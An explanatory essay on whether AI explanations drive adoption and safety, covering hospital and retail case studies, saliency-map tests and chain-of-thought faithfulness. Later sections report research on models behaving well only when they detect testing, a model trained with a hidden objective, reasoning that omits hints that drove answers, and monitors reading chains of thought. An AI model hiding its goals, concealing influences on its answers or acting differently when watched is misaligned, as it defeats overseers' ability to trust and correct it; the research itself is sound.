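Governments often argue that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, attributes slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare partly to distrust, poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards. It does not estimate how much each reason matters. A UK government roadmap from the same year argues that assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems, will build trust and so increase adoption. A US research plan from the 2010s tied trust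 to explanation, claiming that "Truly trustworthy AI requires explainable AI". Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) quote this claim in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. They had reason to doubt it, because they had just brought an opaque model into everyday use in a hospital.

### What makes people use a new technology

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, predicts whether people will use a new product based on whether they believe it is useful and easy to use. These beliefs shape their attitude to the product, which leads to an intention to use it and then to use.

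Explanation is not one of the steps in this theory of adoption, but it could make a system seem both more useful and harder to use. A loan officer who reads that an applicant's low income raised the estimated risk may find the model more useful, but having to read reasons for every applicant also makes it more work to use. Sendak and colleagues stress that a tool can be easy to use without being fully explained. Their example is Intermountain Health Care, a US hospital group that condensed 30 pages of guidelines into two simple measures and cut pressure sores by 80%. According to other theories of adoption, people are also more likely to take up a product if it fits their values and experience, and if they can try it or watch others try it.

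People may also abandon a system after seeing it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm were especially reluctant to choose the algorithm once they had seen its forecasts, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Explanations can't solve this problem on their own, because every useful algorithm makes some mistakes, and a good explanation may make those mistakes easier to see.

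In the three studies of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2016), the same researchers paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. According to the paper's subtitle, even slight modifications are enough. A bank could apply this by letting loan officers move the model's estimate up or down by two percentage points. An officer could then approve an applicant at 26%, just over the bank's limit of 25%, but not one at 31%. She might use the model more willingly without learning how it works.

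In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point out that millions already take advice from Google Search, Netflix and online dating sites. Few of these users could say how the recommendations are made.

### An experiment at a fashion company

Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators to decide how many of each product to send to each store. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested whether allocators would make better use of an algorithm they could understand.

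For half the decisions, the allocators got recommendations from an interpretable algorithm, which took a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. For example, if the weights were 50%, 30% and 20%, and a store had sold ten, six and four handbags, starting with the most recent week, the algorithm would forecast 5 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 7.6, or about eight. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning algorithm that used 16 weeks of sales, plus information such as promotions and holidays. The allocators could not follow how it combined them.

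The allocators accepted more recommendations from the opaque algorithm than from the interpretable one. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money when allocators overruled the interpretable one, Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school.

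DeStefano and colleagues looked for the reason in 31 interviews with 14 employees. They found that allocators made up stories about how the interpretable algorithm's inputs led to its outputs, and used these stories to overrule the algorithm. An allocator might decide that last week's ten handbag sales included purchases by an unusual group of tourists, and send six handbags instead of the recommended eight. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting". It resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, because people who could follow the arithmetic thought they also understood the demand for handbags.

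However, the allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque algorithm. DeStefano et al. think this reassured the allocators when they were unsure what to do, and attribute the result to the combination of opacity and colleagues' involvement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hiding an algorithm's workings is enough to increase its use.

*The risk of algorithm transparency* describes laboratory experiments that come closer to testing transparency by itself, because participants received identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and in how much of them people could see. Participants used the advice much less if they thought the algorithm was too simple for the task, but thinking it too complex had no significant effect. Tapestry's allocators may have reacted the same way to a three-week average, which ignores holidays. A bank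 that replaces an opaque model with a six-row points table could face this reaction too, even if the table predicts defaults equally well.

According to IESE Business School, managers at Zara, another fashion retailer, often departed from a pricing tool's recommendations, especially when they had too many to check. Zara then changed its dashboards to show managers how much revenue their decisions had brought in, in a form that was easier to interpret. Managers followed the tool more after the change, and those who had overridden it most changed the most. But the dashboards showed the results of managers' own decisions, whereas Tapestry's allocators could see how the algorithm worked. A manager who learns that her price changes lost money has a reason to follow the tool next time, and she can't use that information to find fault with its formula.

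### How an opaque model entered a hospital

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection and the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. Doctors disagree about its definition, and experts often disagree about whether a particular patient has it. In 2016, doctors at Duke University's hospital proposed a project to detect and treat it earlier, which led to Sepsis Watch. The system uses a deep learning model to estimate each emergency patient's risk every hour. The scores come without explanations. Sendak and colleagues, who built the system, did not make explainability a priority, partly because the rules for treating sepsis are the same whatever caused it.

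The Sepsis Watch team was more worried that staff would ignore the warnings. An earlier warning system at Duke had interrupted staff more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. The team therefore gave the new system to a small group of specialised nurses, who watched the scores on a tablet. When a patient's risk went above 60%, a nurse phoned the emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat. Only about one in five patients above this threshold turned out to have sepsis, so without the nurses, most of the warnings reaching doctors would again have been false alarms.

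The team also did a good deal to earn trust before the launch:

- Doctors chose the data for the model and helped to set the threshold for a warning.
- The team tested the model on Duke's own records, where it detected more cases early than the other methods they compared, and showed staff individual cases it had caught or missed.
- Four clinicians who had helped with the design tried the system during three silent months before it went live.
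- The team registered a clinical trial, set targets, and discussed switching the system off if it missed them.

Staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on prescription drug labels. It gave the model's accuracy, warned against using the model in intensive care without further tests, and stated that the model was not interpretable and gave no rationale for high scores. The sheet was useful for understanding the system's limits, but it didn't explain why a particular patient had a high score.

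Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses came to trust the model as they saw its predictions come true. The doctors trusted it less, and some still wanted to know how and why it had reached a prediction. They asked the nurses, who did not know either. One doctor had worked out a partial answer. He said that whenever he ordered a blood culture, which tests for infection, a nurse would phone an hour later to say that the patient was at high risk. If he was right, the model's predictions partly reflected what he already suspected.

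The nurses filled the gap by reading the patient's record before phoning, so that they could describe the symptoms and test results. The design team had not planned this. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output need not be explainable, but that a clinical decision still needs reasons, and that connecting the two takes people considerable work. Sepsis Watch shows that a hospital can adopt a model whose output is not explained, provided that staff have the time and skill to find medical reasons for acting on it.

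Explanations might still have won over the doctors, since nobody compared Sepsis Watch with a version that gave reasons. The hospital had made the phone calls part of the nurses' job, so the nurses' use of the system is weak evidence that they would have chosen it. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and most of the researchers in both papers came from Duke.

The evidence that patients benefited is weaker than the evidence that the model is accurate. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model at four sites on about 205,000 patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the one with sepsis higher 91% to 96% of the time. HIMSS, a health technology association, credits the programme with cutting Duke's sepsis deaths by 31%. But the article with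 this claim also promotes the association's scheme for rating hospital software, and other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the fall.

### Chatbots and regulated work

Chatbots have spread much faster than any hospital system. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Users can ask a chatbot for its reasons, but few if any had a reliable account of how the model arrives at its answers when they started using it. The technology acceptance model fits this case well, because anyone can try a chatbot in a minute, see whether the email it drafts is usable, and ignore the draft if it isn't.

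So explanation is clearly not necessary for adoption in general. But the number of users is weak evidence about high-stakes work, because it counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as a doctor who asks about a drug dose. A doctor also has to justify her treatment to the patient, the hospital and possibly a court, while someone trying out a chatbot at home doesn't have to answer to anyone for its mistakes.

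Clinicians often say that they need explanations. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a model on made-up patient records. The model estimated which of four treatments suited a patient from their questionnaire answers. The psychologists valued seeing how uncertain the model was and which answers counted for and against each treatment. They would rely on it only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards, such as a warning about suicide risk. They also wanted continuing evidence of how well the model performed, which an explanation of a single prediction could not provide.

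In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) describe the lack of explanations as one of the main barriers to clinical adoption. They showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of the same prediction, from a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP's chart of how much each input mattered. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting actions. They found the third explanation, a simple rule behind the prediction, too superficial.

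This is evidence of what clinicians like, but nobody in the study had to decide whether to use the prototype with real patients. A survey cited by Haas and colleagues suggests that what people use may differ from what they like. Of 40 computing and healthcare professionals, only 27.5% received explanations from AI systems in routine use. If the rest were using AI without explanations, the lack of explanations had not stopped their employers from adopting it.

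In *Explainable AI*, an article that takes manufacturing as its example, Dvorak, Kopp and colleagues question the common assumption that opacity keeps companies from adopting AI. They write that the main obstacles in small and medium-sized firms are a lack of skills, difficulty putting AI into operation and problems with data. An explanation won't help a factory that has no reliable sensor readings. They expect explanations to be more useful where a mistake would be costly and people have time to study the reasons. A manager planning a new production line has that time, but a worker who must decide at once whether to stop a machine may not.

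### When more use is not better

A company that wants more people to use its system will choose the explanation that increases use the most. It has no commercial reason to mention the system's limits unless customers or the law demand it. It may even have a reason to hide the system's existence. Logg and colleagues report that companies selling algorithmic advice often try hard to present it as the work of humans, and name the clothing service Stitch Fix as an example.

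Suppose a software company tests two explanations on 1,000 cases in which loan officers initially disagree with its model. The officers accept the model's answer in 600 cases with the first explanation and 800 with the second, so the company would choose the second. If the model is right in 70% of these disagreements and the officers are right in the rest, the extra 200 acceptances lead to about 140 better decisions and 60 worse ones. If the model is right in only 40%, they lead to about 80 better decisions and 120 worse ones. The company would see the same increase in acceptance either way.

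The same is true of the result at Tapestry. Using an algorithm whose workings staff couldn't see was profitable there because its recommendations were good. With a bad algorithm, allocators who found faults in its reasoning and overruled it would have saved the company money. The result therefore doesn't show that managers should generally keep staff from seeing how an algorithm works.

Duke's fact sheet shows that an organisation can disclose a system's limits and still get it into use. But Duke built Sepsis Watch itself and, unlike most sellers, would have had to treat any patients the system failed.

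Defenders of adoption as a goal can reply that failing to use a good system also does harm. The best evidence comes from *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, which followed another sepsis model in two emergency departments. In-hospital sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower after the model was introduced. If the model caused the whole difference, a hospital that rejected it for lack of an explanation would have had 19 more deaths for every 1,000 patients with sepsis. However, the study compared periods before and after the introduction, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall. Patients also received antibiotics sooner when nurses reported telling a doctor of their concern, which happened in roughly 55% of cases. This suggests that the benefit depended on staff acting on the warnings.

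An explanation that persuades staff to act on a model as good as this one may save lives. But a company with a poor model can also claim that people will die if hospitals don't use it. A hospital can't tell which company is right until someone has measured what happens to patients.

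## Do explanations make AI systems safer?

An explanation prevents harm only if someone acts differently after reading it. McDermid and colleagues sort explanations by who reads them and when, and their scheme includes three times when a reader could prevent harm. The table illustrates these three times for a hospital model that advises doctors when to take patients off a ventilator.

| When | Who reads the explanation | What the reader can do |
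|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers, regulators, hospital managers | Repair the model or refuse to approve it |
| During use | Doctors | Override the advice for one patient |
| After harm | Accident investigators, courts, developers | Find the cause and stop it from happening again |

On present evidence, supervision during use is the weakest of these safeguards, because users often accept wrong advice even when the explanation shows the error. Supervision also takes time. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations would help the driver of a self-driving car while the car is on the road, but think investigators could use them after a crash.

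If doctors remove a patient's breathing tube on the model's advice and soon have to put it back, an investigator could run the patient's data through the model again and look for the input most responsible for the advice, perhaps a faulty oxygen reading. She could do this only if the hospital had kept the data and the exact version of the model, because an updated model might give different advice for different reasons. McDermid and colleagues argue that explanations suit this purpose, but they report no investigation in which one helped. There is more evidence about using explanations to find faults before release.

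### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. The project also tested a less accurate system that learned readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

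The rule matched the data, in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a model that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have recommended sending them home, without the care that had kept them alive.

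Accuracy testing could not reveal the problem. Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of patients whose records were held back from training. Caruana and colleagues used 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. The asthma patients in both groups came from the same hospitals and had benefited from the same intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk was usually right. A model that rated them high-risk, as they would have been without that care, would have scored worse. The mistake would have shown up only once the model began to change who received treatment.

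The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about similar faults that nobody had noticed. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So they chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. It had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it by hand.

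Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people can still read. It calculates a patient's probability of death, *p*, from a sum:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a baseline for the average patient. Each fᵢ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Doctors can look at every curve as a graph. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, roughly the average in this dataset. If the asthma term were −0.5, to take an invented figure, an otherwise average patient with asthma would have a total of −2.7 and a risk of about 6%. A doctor who changed the term to +0.5 would raise the risk to about 15%.

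The new model, too, showed asthma lowering the risk. It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had not recognised the problem with lung disease or the one with chest pain. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the new model ranked the one who died as higher-risk 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest, so the readable model was no less accurate here.

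Finding the fault is easier than repairing it. The records can't show how often asthma patients would die if hospitals sent them home, so a doctor who redraws the asthma curve has to guess how high to put it. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining may not work either, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. Even finding the fault depended on doctors already knowing that asthma is dangerous. The model also shows the risk jumping at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether those jumps were real.

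In a talk on the same case, Caruana (2017) described a model trained on a million patients that scores very well on test data. He argued that it would still be unsafe to use on real patients until a human expert could understand and edit it. The pneumonia case supports his point that a high score isn't enough to show that a model is safe, but it doesn't show that expert review would find every dangerous pattern.

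### What an explanation supports in a safety case

In safety-critical industries, developers often have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, built part of one for a neural network that predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the tube too early may force doctors to reinsert it urgently, while leaving it in too long increases the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The main claim is therefore that the model's predictions are timely, and it rests on several smaller claims:

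| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The training data are suitable | None yet |
| The choice of model balances accuracy and explainability | Comparison with five other kinds of model |
| Training took the safety requirement into account | The training examples that most influenced one prediction |
| The software works correctly | None yet |
| The model predicts accurately | Results on test data |
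| The model relies on medically valid factors | Feature importance, medical literature and doctors' judgement |
| Small changes in the data do not reverse the prediction | Counterfactuals for one patient |

Explanations provide evidence for three of these claims. To check the training, Jia and colleagues trained one version of the network with patients whose tubes had to go back in within 48 hours, and another without them. They picked a patient for whom the two versions disagreed and calculated which training examples had pushed the prediction the wrong way. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients whose tubes had gone back in. This supported the decision to leave such patients out, though they checked only one prediction.

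For the claim about medically valid factors, Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, a feature-importance method for neural networks. The most important inputs included how sedated the patient was and how much oxygen the ventilator supplied, both of which match a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence. In their earlier paper, McDermid and colleagues compared two networks for the same task. One was 86.5% accurate and gave almost no weight to age or gender, while the other was 87.1% accurate and gave them more. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to ask how the networks used age and gender. However, McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since ignoring a characteristic such as gender rarely removes the risk of bias.

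The claim about valid factors is also weaker than it sounds. Asthma is medically relevant to pneumonia, so a ranking that showed only the size of each feature's influence could have made the pneumonia model look sensible, even though the direction of asthma's influence was wrong. Averages over all patients can also hide a fault that affects only a small group.

The counterfactuals showed that at least five inputs had to change before the network reversed its advice for one patient. Jia and colleagues accept that this cannot show that the network is robust for other patients. They conclude that explanations are a valuable part of a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. The case would also need evidence about the data and the software, and often a clinical trial. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) is more optimistic, arguing that explainability "strongly supports safety",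 partly because it lets experts review a system's decisions. This assumes the experts will notice when a decision is wrong.

A safety case that uses an explanation as evidence also has to show that the explanation is faithful. Jia and colleagues include a separate claim that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice, but they support it with the method's technical advantages and don't test whether it described this network correctly.

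### Testing saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap that marks the parts of an image that mattered to a model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in two ways whether such maps depend on the model at all. In the first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none were left. A map that explained what the network had learned should have changed completely.

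In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "shoe", and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after researchers retrained the network on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

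The simplest method, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed both tests, as did a popular method called GradCAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the simplest method that discards some values to produce a cleaner picture, failed. Its maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Two other methods gave mixed results. The numbers behind their maps changed, but people could still see the bird from the original photograph in the maps.

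A developer could therefore conclude from a map that neatly outlines a bird that the network had learned to recognise birds, even though the same map would have appeared for a network that had learned nothing.

Defenders of saliency maps replied that the test images may have caused some of the failures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object and trained networks to label only one of them. The maps highlighted the right object and differed clearly from a random network's maps, and guided backpropagation passed. If an image contains only one object, even a random network's map may outline it, because there is little else to outline. A hospital would therefore need to test a method on its own scans.

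Other researchers found that the problem did not affect all methods. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the network's gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to randomisation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that a modified method could remove most of the leftover outline.

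These replies weaken the case against particular methods. But a method can pass the tests without producing maps that a developer could use to find a fault, because passing only requires that the maps change when the model changes.

### Explaining to question a model

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, blame part of the field's confusion on researchers pursuing incompatible goals under one name. They divide explanations into two cultures, BLUE and RED, named after the teams that defend and attack computer systems in security exercises. BLUE explanations are for users and other people affected by a system. They serve human values such as trust, fairness and legal rights, so they need to be simple. RED explanations are for the developers and auditors who explore and debug a model. They need to be faithful to the model but can be as complicated as the work requires.

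On this division, the letter telling the loan applicant why the bank refused her is BLUE, while an analysis of whether the model treats postcodes strangely is RED. Biecek and Samek think researchers neglect RED explanations. They looked at highly cited reviews from 2023 and found that most concentrated on trust, fairness and users without technical training. They also complain that journals and conferences often expect researchers to test new methods on ordinary users, which makes it hard to publish a tool meant only for engineers. Their survey of reviews is short and has no systematic count, so it gives examples of the neglect but doesn't show how widespread it is.

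Separating the two purposes helps to answer Rudin's objection that explanations of black-box models must be wrong somewhere. A wrong explanation misinforms a loan applicant, but an engineer can treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the postcode in a thousand applications and checking whether the decisions change. Biecek and Samek recommend using several methods together and comparing models that are equally accurate but behave differently, as the two ventilator networks did. They would also use these techniques on interpretable models, since even ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse.

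Explanations can expose a fault in an AI system. Biecek and Samek cite a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell huskies from wolves. In its training photographs, only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, but only 3 did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25.

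The students could see the snow, and its effect was easy to understand. In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and three co-authors tested the harder case where a person doesn't know what to look for. They trained models to depend on signals they had added to the images and tested three types of explanation: feature importance, the influence of human concepts, and the training examples that mattered most. These methods were ineffective at revealing a signal the user did not already suspect, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature-importance methods also sometimes wrongly indicated that a model relied on a signal.

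An engineer can catch a false alarm of this kind by testing the model directly, but she has no reason to test for a fault that no explanation points to. Explanations are therefore more useful for following up a suspicion than for showing that a model has no hidden faults, which were the pneumonia researchers' main worry.

### Studying language models from the inside

The models behind chatbots are too large for anyone to read the way a person can read the pneumonia model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular ideas or steps in a calculation. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In Biecek and Samek's terms, these are RED explanations, because their readers are developers and auditors.

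Developers have begun to use this research before releasing a model. Anthropic described such work in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with the model in September 2025. The model often recognised that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour in tests might not carry over to real use. Anthropic's researchers found that internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests.

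The pneumonia model had a similar problem, because its good test results depended on intensive care that patients might not receive once hospitals used the model. In both cases, looking inside the model revealed a reason to doubt a good score. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its researchers were looking for something they already suspected. The company still judged its model better behaved than its predecessors and released it, relying on many other tests too.

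Another experiment at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a fault without knowing what it was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the goal, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This is encouraging, but because the successful teams could also search the training data, the result does not show how much studying the internals helped.

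Researchers who work on these methods doubt that the methods can provide strong assurance of safety. When Anthropic published a technique for tracing a language model's internal steps in March 2025, it reported that the technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then the traces captured just part of the computation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that current methods are unlikely to give high confidence that an advanced model is not deceiving people. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, because their tools leave much of the model's activity unexplained. He recommends using interpretability alongside other safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses.

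In a safety case, a pattern found inside a model can be strong evidence of a particular fault, especially if suppressing the pattern changes the model's behaviour. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of safety. A regulator would need to know how often the same search finds faults that researchers have planted to judge such a result.

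## What changes when a language model explains itself in words?

Few people who wonder why a chatbot gave an answer can study its internals, so they ask the chatbot. Its developers have trained it to write text that people like, including its explanations.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

Suppose the bank has a language model assess loan applications, and the model writes "refuse" before it writes its reasons. A language model generates text a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the reasons written afterwards can't have contributed to the refusal. They justify an answer the model has already given.

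A model writes its chain of thought before its answer. If it writes "her income is low for a loan of this size" before deciding, that sentence can affect the decision. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought because this makes them better at hard problems. But the written reasoning may not affect the decision, since the model's internal computation may already favour refusing the loan before it writes the first word.

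*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes failures both in explanations given after an answer and in chains of thought. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found a kind of lookup table for approximate sums, working alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as children learn at school, and didn't mention the lookup. In another case, a model wrote in its chain of thought that the longest side of a triangle was 16, then added the correct length, 13, to the other two sides without noting the correction. The 13 must have come from a calculation that was not in the text.

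Neither text would look odd to most readers. According to Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), chains of thought sound like a tutor helping a student. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness to the reader as a quality that researchers have to measure separately from faithfulness and plausibility.

### Longer explanations and users' confidence

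Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether a model's explanations help people judge when it is right. They gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and gave GPT-4o trivia questions. For each question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer and had it write an explanation. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

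The models' probabilities were fairly informative. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a model had assigned the higher probability to the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the explanations gave the right answer the higher estimate only 59% to 60% of the time (guessing would get 50%). On the multiple-choice questions, these readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

In the second experiment, with 179 other people, each explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. The explanations also varied in length. GPT-3.5's long ones had a median of 115 words, its short ones had a median of 34, and the briefest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from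 wrong ones. They were more confident in a right answer than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

The statements of confidence were more useful. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's probability, people's estimates followed the models' accuracy more closely. People still didn't answer more questions correctly, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

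Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained this problem into the models. Companies adjust their models to produce the answers human raters prefer, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. The models in the study are now old. Most participants also knew little about the subjects, so a specialist reading about her own field might pay more attention to the content. In the 2026 experiments on reliance, a language model's explanations improved students' answers to law school questions but not to visual puzzles.

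### Planting a hint

Since readers can't recognise a faithful explanation by its style, researchers change something in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. In the loan example, they would take an application the model had approved, add the line "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one", and run the model again. If the model now refuses the application, the added line changed the decision, provided that the model always gives the same decision when the file is unchanged. If the explanation cites only income and debts, it has left out the line that led to the refusal.

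Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. In one version, the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's example multiple-choice questions. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and that their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, while the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

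Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which its developers had not trained to reason at length. The rate therefore depends on the hints as well as the model.

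*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models, and checked whether the reasoning and the final answer each mentioned the hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

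Someone who saw only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also read the reasoning. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint far more often than in Anthropic's study, but the models and hints were different, so this doesn't show that newer models are more faithful.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model interpretable. They require its steps to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include every relevant cause. They doubt that current models can meet this standard, because the models compute many things in parallel, while a text describes one thing at a time. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. Yet of 1,000 recent papers that used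 chains of thought, 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. They ran it on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint. They then put these failures through other tests, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. A chain passed if the answer changed, since this meant the text had mattered. More than 20% of the failures passed under many conditions, and 60% did under one.

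They also found that a hint can affect a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, the branch manager's remark might lead the loan model to describe the applicant's income more negatively, and that description might lead it to refuse the loan. The reasoning would then help cause the decision, but it wouldn't reveal why the model described her income so negatively.

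Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains of thought for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it reached about 90% for one model. But a user normally sees only one attempt, which may be much less likely to mention the hint. If each attempt had only a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 did would still be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the formatting of the question.

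The dispute is partly about terminology, since Barez and colleagues call an explanation unfaithful if it omits a relevant cause. For the applicant, the manager's remark is the most important fact about why she was refused, and an explanation that omits it is inadequate whether or not researchers call it unfaithful.

Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data, but justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient's symptoms, as she would a colleague's. If the argument holds up, she has a reason to accept this diagnosis. But she hasn't learned how the model works, so she can't infer that it will be right about the next patient.

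### Reading the reasoning for signs of danger

People who oversee AI systems can use a chain of thought for a more limited purpose, which is to detect misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommends having automated monitors read models' reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, so that developers can block an action or investigate it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour this way.

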